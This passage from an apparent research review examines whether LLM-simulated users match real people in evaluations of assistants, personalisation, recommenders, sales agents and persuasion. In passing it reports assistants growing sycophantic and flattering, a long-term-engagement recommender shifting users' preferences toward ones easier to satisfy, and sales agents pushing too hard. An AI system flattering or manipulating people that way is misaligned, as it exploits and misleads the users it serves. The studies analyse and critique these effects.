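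Shuffling spread this bias equally across all four assistants, so it largely disappeared from the averages but remained in each individual ranking. Without shuffling, a developer who always listed their own assistant first would have seen it win easily. Averaging several rankings of the same conversations, each presented in a different order, should remove much of the bias and might raise the individual agreement somewhat, but it can't add preferences that the simulator lacks.

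### Different conversations and different reactions

The simulated users also raised different topics from real people. When asked for something controversial or personal, they tended to choose familiar debates such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Only real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, immigration to the UK, or events from after GPT-4o's training ended.

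The simulated users resembled one another far more than real people did. Kirk and colleagues measured how far apart any two users' messages were in meaning. In every domain, more than 90 percent of real pairs were further apart than some cutoff, and more than 90 percent of simulated pairs were closer together than it. The loss of variety was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where real people's conversations varied most. An assistant tested on these simulated users therefore has nearly the same conversation about emotional troubles with each of them.

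GPT-5.4 scored the users' manner from 1 to 10:

| Average score | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering or agreeing with the assistant | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Repeating phrases from the profile | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Writing naturally | 7.3 | 2.3 |

Other prompted simulators have shown these faults too, but here the faults also changed how the assistants replied. The same four assistants were more flattering, more specific and more willing to state opinions with simulated users than with people. A simulated test therefore measures preferences between replies that real users would not have received.

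To see how each side influenced the other, the researchers took conversations with at least three user turns and scored every turn for sycophancy (excessive praise and agreement) and for relationship-seeking (acting like a friend). They then predicted each side's score from the other side's previous turn, allowing for its own previous score. A positive coefficient means that more of the behaviour on one side was followed by more of it on the other:

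| Influence on the next turn | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, assistant to user | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Sycophancy, user to assistant | 0.151 | −0.084 |
| Relationship-seeking, assistant to user | 0.074 | −0.016 |
| Relationship-seeking, user to assistant | 0.139 | −0.084 |

With people, both behaviours were self-reinforcing, as a warmer message led to a warmer reply, which led to another warmer message. With simulated users, the assistant became less warm when the user became more effusive. The simulated user's friendliness hardly responded to the assistant (the estimate of −0.016 is not statistically significant) and mostly carried over from its own previous turn.

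The coefficients are small, and they show what tended to follow what, which doesn't establish cause. The simulated users also started from much higher scores, which may have left the assistants less room to respond in kind. The direction of the error is still worrying for developers, because an assistant that slowly becomes more flattering over a conversation with a person could appear to correct itself in a simulated test.

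### What this means for personalisation methods

Kirk and colleagues point out that researchers have usually relied on simulated users to test methods that learn individual preferences. In such a test, a prompt gives a language model the user's preferences, such as short and formal answers, and the same kind of model then judges whether the answers match. A good result shows that the method can learn a preference that a language model expresses consistently. It is only weak evidence that the method can learn the preferences of real people, who may not know them, may describe them badly and may express them inconsistently. In PRISM-X, people ranked one assistant first but rated another highest almost a third of the time.

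Personalisation improves on a single well-trained assistant only by accounting for how people differ from the average. The simulated users mostly got these differences wrong, so averaging over more simulated users doesn't help.

Fine-tuning on preferences made the assistants more sycophantic. The simulated users also did not help detect this, because they favored sycophancy in their rankings about as much as people did.

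PRISM-X used one model with a fairly simple prompt, and Kirk and colleagues present it as a test of common practice rather than of the best that simulators can do. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with a newer simulator. The closest evidence on whether larger models do better is mixed. Naous and colleagues compared simulators' ratings with real people's and found that the correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.34 as the prompted models grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, but the trained simulators of those two sizes both reached 0.38.

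### Richer personas and the average answer

Survey researchers have tried to improve simulations by giving models a longer description of each person. These models, called "digital twins", receive a person's earlier answers and predict how they will answer new questions. Their published accuracy is often high. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins of the participants in Twin-2K-500, a survey with more than 500 questions, were 71.7 percent accurate, which is about 88 percent of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers.

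Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, show that such figures can be reached without knowing anything about the person. Suppose people rate their liking for jazz at 60 out of 100 on average, and one person answers 80. This person tends to give answers 5 points above average on everything, likes jazz a further 13 points more than that, and happened to answer 2 points higher today than they usually would:

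$$80 = \underbrace{60}_{\text{average answer}} + \underbrace{5}_{\text{person}} + \underbrace{13}_{\text{person and question}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{noise}}.$$

A model that predicts 60 for everybody is off by only 20 points here and by less for most people, so it scores well on accuracy. It also correctly predicts that people like jazz more than root canals, which raises any correlation calculated across questions.

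Ahn and colleagues therefore compared language models with the average answer of the other participants. They also subtracted the average from both the real and the predicted answers and measured how much of the remaining variation the model explained:

| Data and model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Individual variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 new studies with people from the Twin-2K-500 pool, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
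| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer was more accurate than the models' predictions every time. The models did learn something about individuals, since the 4.4 percent fell almost to zero when the researchers gave each person in the first data set someone else's predictions. But what they learned did not make up for their errors about the average.

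People's inconsistency only partly explains why their answers are hard to predict. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so noise can be separated from stable differences between people. Of the variation around the average answers, 39 percent was noise, which no model could be expected to predict. Another 6 percent was the person's general tendency to answer high or low, and the remaining 55 percent was a stable reaction to the particular question. GPT-4.1 mini recovered about a tenth of this last part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent of it.

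In the 18 new studies, GPT-4.1 explained more of the individual variation when the persona was richer: 0.1 percent with an empty persona, 2.2 percent with demographics and 4.4 percent with the full record of the person's earlier surveys. Newer models did no better, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two others explaining between 2.2 and 3.4 percent.

The records contained more information than the models used. A simple regression on the same records explained 9.0 percent in the new studies and 15.4 percent in Twin-2K-500. The regression had the advantage of being fitted to other people's answers to the same questions, which showed, for instance, which earlier answers go with liking jazz. The language model had to infer such links without those answers. The models also did much better when the persona was clearly relevant to the question, as with people's support for government policies.

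Fine-tuning on human answers made the model's predictions more varied but worse at capturing how individual people react to particular questions. In the new studies, the spread of the predicted answers rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but the variation explained by people's reactions to particular questions dropped from 4.3 to 1.7 percent. A comparison of whole populations would miss this drop, because the simulated population looked nearly as varied as the real one.

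Other studies have also found that accuracy on average is a poor guide to accuracy for individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this for personality questionnaires, with GPT-4 as a partial exception. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites an experiment with a larger set of psychological tests, in which adding a persona to an ordinary chat model did not improve predictions of individuals. This evidence concerns survey answers rather than people's opinions of an assistant, but in PRISM-X a fixed ranking rivalled GPT-4o, which suggests that the two cases are alike.

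### Learning from what people chose

People's earlier answers predict their later ones much better than a persona does, so another option is to train the simulator on records of what people chose. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this for recommender systems in *Mirroring Users*, using data from eight domains that included news, films, books and games. The simulator reads a short profile of a person, their history (such as films with the ratings they gave) and a list of items, then has to pick the item that the person picked.

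A record of clicks doesn't contain the reasons for them, so the researchers had language models write possible ones. For each case, a small model and a larger one each wrote ten accounts of how the person might have decided, covering what prompted them, what they noticed about the items and how they weighed them up. The researchers kept cases where the small model was much less certain than the larger one, since it had most to learn from these. They discarded a case if none of the accounts led to the item the person had picked, reasoning that the click was probably accidental. After an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, they used the remaining cases for DPO, pairing an account that led to the right item with one that led to a wrong item.

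With five items in the list, guessing would be right 20 percent of the time:

| Simulator | News, lists people really saw | Seven other domains, constructed lists |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 19.9% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 34.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.0% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.8% | 47.7% |

Training a 3-billion-parameter model on only about 10,000 such cases let it match or outperform the much larger models. Most of the gain came from the choices and the written reasons, since training on randomly selected cases with reasons already reached 31.4 and 53.9 percent.

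The result for news is modest, but more trustworthy than those for the other domains. In those domains, the data didn't record what else had been on the screen, so the researchers built lists by adding items the person might have seen, some drawn at random. The person never turned those items down, so a simulator could do well by recognising which items look out of place, without knowing what the person would have chosen from a real list. News choices may also be harder to predict than book choices, so the lists may not explain the whole difference.

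The item-mean problem applies here too. If most people would pick the same film from a list, a simulator that always picks it will be right about most of them. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training works because the records contain preferences that are consistent across users. Discarding choices that no explanation could account for may push the simulator further toward common preferences, since an unusual taste can look like an accidental click.

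Shared preferences may be enough for simulated users to help improve a recommender. The researchers let a recommender make suggestions to the simulated users and added the users' choices to the recommender's training data. With one common algorithm and a collection of film ratings, recall among the top ten recommendations rose from 8.8 to 10.0 percent. Using the untrained model's choices instead raised it to 9.5 percent, so more than half the gain didn't depend on training the simulator. But these simulated users always pick something, so they can't represent someone who looks at the list and leaves without choosing.

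### Letting the real person supply the differences

Two personalisation methods use synthetic users in training but learn individual preferences from real people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) first used synthetic preferences to identify general features of an answer that users may care about. It then showed 28 volunteers pairs of answers and used each person's first 15 choices to estimate how much that person cared about each feature. On the next 15 pairs, volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 57 to 77 percent).

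*FSPO* (2025) also trains an assistant on synthetic preferences, then shows it a few of the real user's choices as examples. In a preliminary study with people, participants preferred the assistant's answers to those of the untrained base model 68 percent of the time and to those of a fine-tuned model without personalisation 72 percent of the time.

These results show that training on simulated preferences can produce an assistant that real people like. The synthetic users only had to cover the ways in which people differ, which is much easier than matching particular people. The first result is more convincing because OpenAI had already aligned GPT-4o with people's general preferences. But neither study with people included an assistant trained by preference optimisation on the same data without personalisation. PRISM-X did, and its pooled assistant came within 1.5 points of the personalised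 one. Some of the volunteers' approval may therefore reflect improvements that almost anyone would have liked.

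## Whether simulated users change their minds as people do

Simulated users can match people's average preferences (level fidelity) and still react differently from people when an assistant changes its behaviour. The outcome of a test then depends more on whether they react as people do (effect fidelity) than on level fidelity, especially if the assistant is meant to persuade, sell or advise.

Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of real users who do something with an old and a new assistant, and $\hat p_0$ and $\hat p_1$ the shares of simulated users who do. The level errors are $e_0 = \hat p_0 - p_0$ and $e_1 = \hat p_1 - p_1$, and the error in the estimated effect of the new assistant is

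$$(\hat p_1 - \hat p_0) - (p_1 - p_0) = e_1 - e_0.$$

If a simulator overstates the sales rates of two assistants by the same amount, it still measures the difference between them correctly, but even small errors can mislead when they are unequal. Suppose the new assistant raises the real sales rate from 20 to 23 percent, while the simulator shows a fall from 22 to 21 percent. Both simulated rates are within two points of the real ones, but a developer who relied on them would reject the better assistant.

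### Realistic answers and realistic effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether simulators that give realistic answers also estimate treatment effects accurately. They used an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Participants did either no exercise or one of 11 designed to change their views on climate change, such as writing a letter to a future generation. They then answered questions about their beliefs and the policies they supported, and could do a task that got up to eight trees planted. Three small language models, including GPT-4o mini, answered for each participant from a profile.

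Li and Ji compared the models with two simple regressions, which had the advantage of being fitted to human answers. All errors are on a 100-point scale:

| | Average error in one person's answer | Average error in the effect of an exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models predicted answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in estimating effects were twice as large. Across countries, the correlation between errors in predicting answers and errors in estimating effects was only 0.10.

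Li and Ji selected prompts for realism using only people who had done no exercise, as a developer without experimental results would have to. The most realistic prompt, which included real answers from similar people, increased the error in effects for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting with Claude 3 Haiku, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that had the model reason from a person's values to their actions reduced the error in eight of nine combinations, but it didn't consistently improve realism, so a developer selecting for realism could easily have rejected it.

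One likely cause is that the models' answers linked beliefs to actions more closely than people's do. The correlation between climate beliefs and tree planting was 0.11 among people and 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt that improved the simulated effects raised the correlation to 0.75. The models were also small and answered surveys instead of holding conversations, so user simulators may not make errors of the same size.

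### Reacting to disagreement

ConvApparel measured reactions by randomly assigning shoppers to a good or a bad assistant, but most logs contain no such experiment. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) instead used moments in WildChat when the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated as their own. Each simulator was given the same conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. An LLM judge then labelled the real and simulated messages without knowing which were which. It counted a message as pushback if the user doubted or rejected what the assistant had said or insisted on their own position.

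Among those who replied, real users pushed back after 20.5 percent of challenges and 8.2 percent of endorsements. The main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1 percent of both. Huang calls the difference between the two changes the stance gap:

$$D = (27.1 - 27.1) - (20.5 - 8.2) = -12.3 \text{ points},$$

or −0.12 as a proportion, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.17 to −0.08. A negative gap means that the simulator responds less than people do to whether the assistant agrees with them. Other simulators did better:

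| Simulator | Simulated pushback after a challenge / an endorsement | Real pushback in the same conversations | Stance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% / 27.1% | 20.5% / 8.2% | −0.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% / 25.6% | 19.7% / 7.9% | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% / 33.0% | 21.4% / 9.4% | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% / 23.6% | 21.2% / 9.4% | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% / 7.1% | 21.2% / 9.4% | −0.05 |

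Sonnet 5.5 pushed back far too often, but its response to the assistant's stance was more human-like than Luna's. A developer who chose a simulator by its overall rate of pushback would choose Luna. The Claude results come from only about 200 conversations, so they are too imprecise to rank the Claude models.

Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was right, as judged by another language model:

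| | Real users | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, assistant judged right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, assistant judged wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, assistant judged right | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement, assistant judged wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, the user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, because the fall takes infinite time and the hole evaporates first. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the horizon. The real user then restated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, argued against the user's own position by objecting that the infinite time was an artefact of the coordinate system.

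In tests of sycophancy, a simulated user presses an assistant to abandon a correct answer. A simulated user like Luna pushes back mostly when the assistant is wrong, so the test mainly checks whether the assistant accepts valid corrections.

Sol, Sonnet and Opus also pushed back more when the assistant was judged wrong. This behavior resembles that of the simulated pupils who knew too much for their age, although Huang did not measure what the simulators or the users knew.

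Two remedies had limited success. Showing Luna how three real users had reacted to the same kind of stance brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but it still pushed back about equally often after challenges (24.0 percent) and endorsements (23.5 percent). Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, produced a 12-point gap between the two rates, close to the 10-point gap among real users in that sample. But most of the improvement came from Luna disputing fewer endorsements of its own mistaken claims. It disputed challenges it considered wrong almost as often as before (52.0 percent, down from 53.7). Since the prompt told Luna what to react to, the improvement may also just reflect Luna following that instruction.

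The size of Luna's stance gap depends on how one kind of evasion is counted. Luna answered 21.2 percent of challenges by saying that the assistant had misread its request, as in "I meant ...", compared with 5.7 percent for real users. Some of these messages restate the original position in different words. Counting between 30 and 50 percent of them as pushback shrinks the gap to between −0.08 and −0.05. Counting all of them removes the gap but not the dependence on correctness. Language models assigned all the labels, and one alternative judge found almost no gap in a sample of 100 conversations, so the evidence for Luna's fact-checking is stronger than the evidence for any exact value of $D$.

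The users the assistant challenged may have differed from those it endorsed. This is less of a problem than in an ordinary comparison, because the simulator was given the same conversations. A perfect simulator would reproduce any differences between users that were visible in them, so its stance gap would be close to zero.

### Deciding whether to buy

A customer's interest can also rise or fall over a whole conversation. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied this using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. The parent paid in 793 of them. This evidence is valuable because these customers had their own reasons to buy or leave, unlike participants with an assigned task.

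Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at three points, 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through the customer's messages, and had Claude write the next message from the conversation so far and the parent's profile. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages for engagement as resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The depth bias, which is the simulated score minus the real one, averaged +0.09 for customers who eventually bought and +0.40 for those who did not.

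Chen concludes that the simulator reproduces buyers almost exactly but can't represent people who lose interest. For example, where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. Among non-buyers, 25.1 percent of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. The main measure is the difference between the two groups, 0.40 − 0.09, or about 0.30, which Chen says would be zero for a perfect simulator.

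A perfect simulator would in fact show a positive contrast. Suppose many customers have had the same conversation so far, and half of them will buy. Their next messages already reflect their decisions, so future buyers write at depth 3 and future non-buyers at depth 1. The simulator can't know which kind of customer it is playing. The best it can do is to write at depth 3 half the time and depth 1 the other half, which matches the real customers exactly and averages 2:

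| | Real average | Simulated average | Depth bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future buyers | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Future non-buyers | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| All customers | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The contrast is 1 − (−1), or 2, although the simulator has no fault at all. In general, with $d$ for the real depth and $\hat d$ for the simulated depth, the contrast is

$$\big(\bar d_{buyers} - \bar d_{non\text{-}buyers}\big) - \big(\hat d_{buyers} - \hat d_{non\text{-}buyers}\big),$$

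where each term is an average over the group. The real difference contains everything the next message reveals about the decision. The simulated difference contains only what the earlier conversation and the profile revealed. Chen proves that a shift affecting all simulated customers equally cancels out of the contrast, which is correct, but the extra information in the real message doesn't cancel. Huang's comparison avoids this problem because it groups conversations by what the assistant said, which the simulator can read.

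The average bias over all customers is a sounder measure. Chen's sample contained about equal numbers of buyers and non-buyers, but only 28 percent of customers in the full data bought. Weighting the published figures by the real shares gives:

| Simulator | Non-buyers | Buyers | Contrast | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, ordinary prompt | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek, ordinary prompt | +0.43 | +0.10 | 0.33 | +0.33 |
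| Claude, told it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 | +0.02 |

The simulators with an ordinary prompt therefore showed too much interest on average. They probably also showed too much interest when playing buyers, since a perfect simulator would have scored below zero with that group.

The last row shows a positive bias for non-buyers, a negative one for buyers and an average near zero, which is the pattern a perfect simulator would produce. Chen reads it as a failed remedy that moved the error from non-buyers to buyers, but the contrast between the two groups is no evidence that the instruction failed. The pattern doesn't prove that the instruction worked either, because simulated users can lose interest in the wrong conversations even when the average is right.

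The contrast also grew over the conversation, from 0.05 at the first point to 0.15 and then 0.71. Chen attributes this to real non-buyers losing interest in a way the simulator can't reproduce. But Chen also cut each buyer's conversation at the moment of payment, so the last real message examined often came just before payment and revealed much about the decision. The weighted average bias did not grow steadily. It was about +0.24, +0.39 and +0.30 at the three points.

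The comparison by sales tactic is the most reliable, because the simulator reads the agent's last message. After a neutral question, 3.5 percent of real customers and 4.7 percent of simulated ones were considering a purchase. After a sales pitch, the shares were 45.3 and 75.2 percent. The difference between the two tactics was 42 points with real customers and 71 with simulated ones. After an attempt to close the sale, 18.9 percent of real customers resisted, but only 10.7 percent of simulated ones did. An agent trained on these reactions would learn to pitch more often than it should with real customers, as in the example of the invented computer shop, where simulated customers gave in too easily to pressure.

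Chen proposes building simulators that reduce the contrast to zero. A simulator could do so only if it had advance information about who would buy, which would bring back look-ahead bias. A better target would be zero bias within each group of customers who seemed about equally likely to buy, judging from the conversation so far.

Like other same-prefix comparisons, the study doesn't show what happens when a simulated customer's own earlier enthusiasm influences the agent. In PRISM-X, users and assistants influenced each other differently when the users were simulated than when they were real people.

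### Changing an opinion

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compares how easily language models persuade people and simulated voters. In the human experiment, 8,913 participants rated their agreement with statements such as one calling for a ban on disposable plastic, then discussed them with a model that tried to move them the other way. In the simulated experiment, o4-mini played every voter, with starting opinions drawn from the human distribution. These are the results for five of the nine models tested in both:

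| Model doing the persuading | People persuaded | Simulated voters persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |

Simulated voters were easier to persuade than people in every case. With Claude Sonnet 4, their opinions also moved further, by an average of 3.36 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.36 for people.

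The models' success rates with real people and with simulated voters follow only partly similar trends, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 across all nine models. GPT-4o's success rate was 11 percentage points lower than o4-mini's with real people, but 35 points higher with simulated voters. Shanghai AI Lab describes the trends as similar and suggests that simulated voters could become useful if researchers corrected for the deviation. Subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score could not correct the reversed order of GPT-4o and o4-mini.

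Simulated users also tend to conform to a group. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which people rated a political statement, saw other participants' ratings and could then change their own. Twelve language models each played 341 of the participants, using each person's demographics and personality scores. On average, the models changed their ratings more than people did.

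The researchers also correlated each person's change in rating with the distance between their first rating and the average rating they saw. This correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55 for one of them. So the models changed their ratings more than people did and generally followed the group more consistently. How much a model changed its rating was a poor predictor of how much the person it represented had changed theirs.

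Simulated users aren't always too easy to persuade. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark replies that changed it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

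The models were right 54 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers report this as a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.08 to 0.18. Given that half of the replies had succeeded, the published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 percent of all replies and GLM-4.7 about 33 percent.

A small change to the prompt had an even larger effect. When the researchers asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an observer instead of playing the poster, all eight accepted fewer replies. Gemini's acceptance rate fell from about 80 to 20 percent. How easily a simulated user changes its mind may therefore depend more on the prompt than on the argument.

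The low agreement alone is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The models had no information about the posters beyond their posts, and the study included no predictions by other people for comparison. As with the sales conversations, the replies are grouped by what one particular person did, which even a perfect simulator couldn't always predict.

Posters and models were persuaded by different kinds of argument. Replies that used different words from the original post, which suggests new ideas, persuaded posters more often but the models less often. Confident language made replies more persuasive to posters but not to the models. Purely emotional replies changed 42 percent of posters' minds but only 24 percent of the models' judgements, although only about 1 percent of replies were purely emotional. An assistant trained to persuade these models would learn to stay close to what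 the user had already said.

### Interests over months

Direct evidence on longer periods is scarce. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, built a benchmark called OmniBehavior from three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. It contains 2.12 million interactions across videos, live streams, advertisements, shopping and searches.

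The researchers measured how much a user's interests changed by sorting each day's activity into categories and comparing consecutive days. If $C_t$ is the set of categories on day $t$, the drift is

$$1 - \frac{|C_t \cap C_{t+1}|}{|C_t \cup C_{t+1}|}.$$

If someone looks at news, cooking and games one day and cooking, games and football the next, the two days have two of four categories in common, so the drift is 0.5. Average drift was 0.63 for real users and 0.17 for synthetic ones.

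Average drift measures how much a user's viewing varies from day to day, which isn't the same as a change in preferences. A user with six permanent interests who looks at three of them each day, chosen at random, would have an average drift of 0.635 between consecutive days. That is almost exactly the real figure, although this user's preferences never change. Someone who slowly and permanently lost interest in news would hardly raise the average. Kuaishou's recommendations also affect which categories a person sees.

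The synthetic users came from LoCoMo, an existing collection of generated long-term conversations, so the comparison doesn't test current simulators either. Those conversations also differ from a video app's logs in ways other than how realistic the users are. The synthetic users' activity was much more repetitive, but that doesn't show whether a simulated user's preferences would develop as a real person's do.

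For the same benchmark, the researchers also traced 180 purchases and similar decisions back through the logs. A language model proposed the path to each decision, and people checked it. More than 60 percent of the decisions relied on something the user had done more than three days earlier. In one case, a search for the Xiaomi brand led to a purchase 12 days later, after several videos and a live stream. These paths can't prove what caused a purchase, but they suggest that a simulator limited to one conversation misses part of how people decide.

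Researchers gave models a user's history and asked them to predict the user's next action, such as a like or a purchase. The user's own history clearly improved predictions, while another user's history was no better than none. Extending the history from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens did not consistently help. The simulated users were also too active and too similar to one another, so a simulation over months could build up interest that real people would never have shown.

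### Learning how preferences shift

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used logs to learn a model of how users' preferences change, rather than prompting a language model to imagine the changes. They were concerned that a recommender rewarded for long-term engagement might shift people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

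A log records the list of items a person saw and the one they chose, but not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues represent preferences as a list of numbers $u$ and an item as a list $x$, so that the item's value to the person is $u \cdot x$. They assume that people choose from a list with probabilities

$$P(x \mid u) \propto e^{\beta\, u\cdot x}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and two items worth 2 and 1, the person picks the better one 73 percent of the time. A neural network estimates the person's current preferences from the previous lists and choices. The choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until these predictions match the logged choices well.

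To preview a new recommender, the software has it pick a list for a user, draws a simulated choice, adds the list and the choice to the user's history, and estimates the user's preferences again. Repeating these steps produces a possible future for each user, including how their preferences would change.

Users' preferences would change somewhat anyway, so the researchers need a baseline. They use the preferences users would develop if they received random recommendations, and call these changes natural preference shifts. They then ask how much a user would have valued the recommender's chosen items with their initial preferences and with these natural ones. The scores fall if users value the items only because the recommender changed their preferences.

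The researchers tested this on artificial users whose preferences followed programmed rules, so that the true preferences were known. The first table compares recommenders trained with full access to those rules:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
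| Long-term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender achieved the highest engagement by moving nearly all users to the same preferences. Their eventual choices were worthless by their original standards. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement somewhat.

A developer would have only the learned model, both to train the recommender and to evaluate it. The estimates then still ranked the recommenders correctly but flattered the harmful one:

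| Trained against the learned model | Sum of the three values, estimated | Sum of the three values, true |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| With the penalty | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The learned model was accurate for the careful recommender but overestimated the other's performance by more than a factor of two. Its effect fidelity was good enough to choose between these two, but might not be for two recommenders that perform more similarly.

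The experiment shows that logs can contain enough information to recover changing preferences when users behave as the method assumes. The artificial users made only ten choices each, and the training data came from a mixture of recommenders, which helped the model learn how different recommendations affect users. Real preferences also depend on friends, news and beliefs that the log doesn't record. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not transfer to real people. Researchers can't observe real people's true preferences directly, so they can't check the estimates against them.

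### When the assistant changes who the user is

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simulated user may change with the assistant it talks to, even when its persona stays the same. Developers comparing two assistants usually give the simulator the same persona with each, assuming that this keeps the user constant. But a persona such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most of the person unspecified, and the language model fills in the rest from the conversation. The simulator may start writing as a serious athlete if a health coach uses technical language, or as someone who rarely exercises if the coach speaks in general terms. Lin and colleagues call this user drift.

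Suppose that athletes are satisfied with either coach 40 percent of the time and other people 80 percent of the time, so the coaches are equally good. The simulator plays an athlete in 90 percent of conversations with the technical coach and 10 percent of those with the general one. The satisfaction rates are then

$$0.9 \times 40 + 0.1 \times 80 = 44\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times 40 + 0.9 \times 80 = 76\%.$$

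The general coach appears 32 points better only because it had different users. In a real experiment, random assignment would give both coaches the same mix of people.

Lin and colleagues detect drift by asking the simulated user about things the assistant can't have changed, such as race, citizenship or whether they had heard of a film before the conversation. In their experiments, an assistant discussed a book or film either favourably or unfavourably, or a leading statement came before a survey question. The answers to these control questions often differed between the two versions, by amounts that varied with the model and the topic. With a limited number of conversations, some difference will appear by chance, and real people might also answer a few of the control questions, such as those on political ideology, differently after a leading statement.

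To reduce the drift, the researchers make the persona more specific. They ask the simulated user further questions in both versions of the experiment, pick one of the answers at random and add it to the persona for both. Answers closely related to the experiment, such as opinions on the subject of the survey question, usually reduced the drift, but general facts such as region, income and education sometimes increased it. The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates.

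Lin and colleagues did not compare the corrected effects with those in real people, so the estimates could be stable but still wrong. For example, a simulator that plays the same person throughout may still be too easy to persuade.
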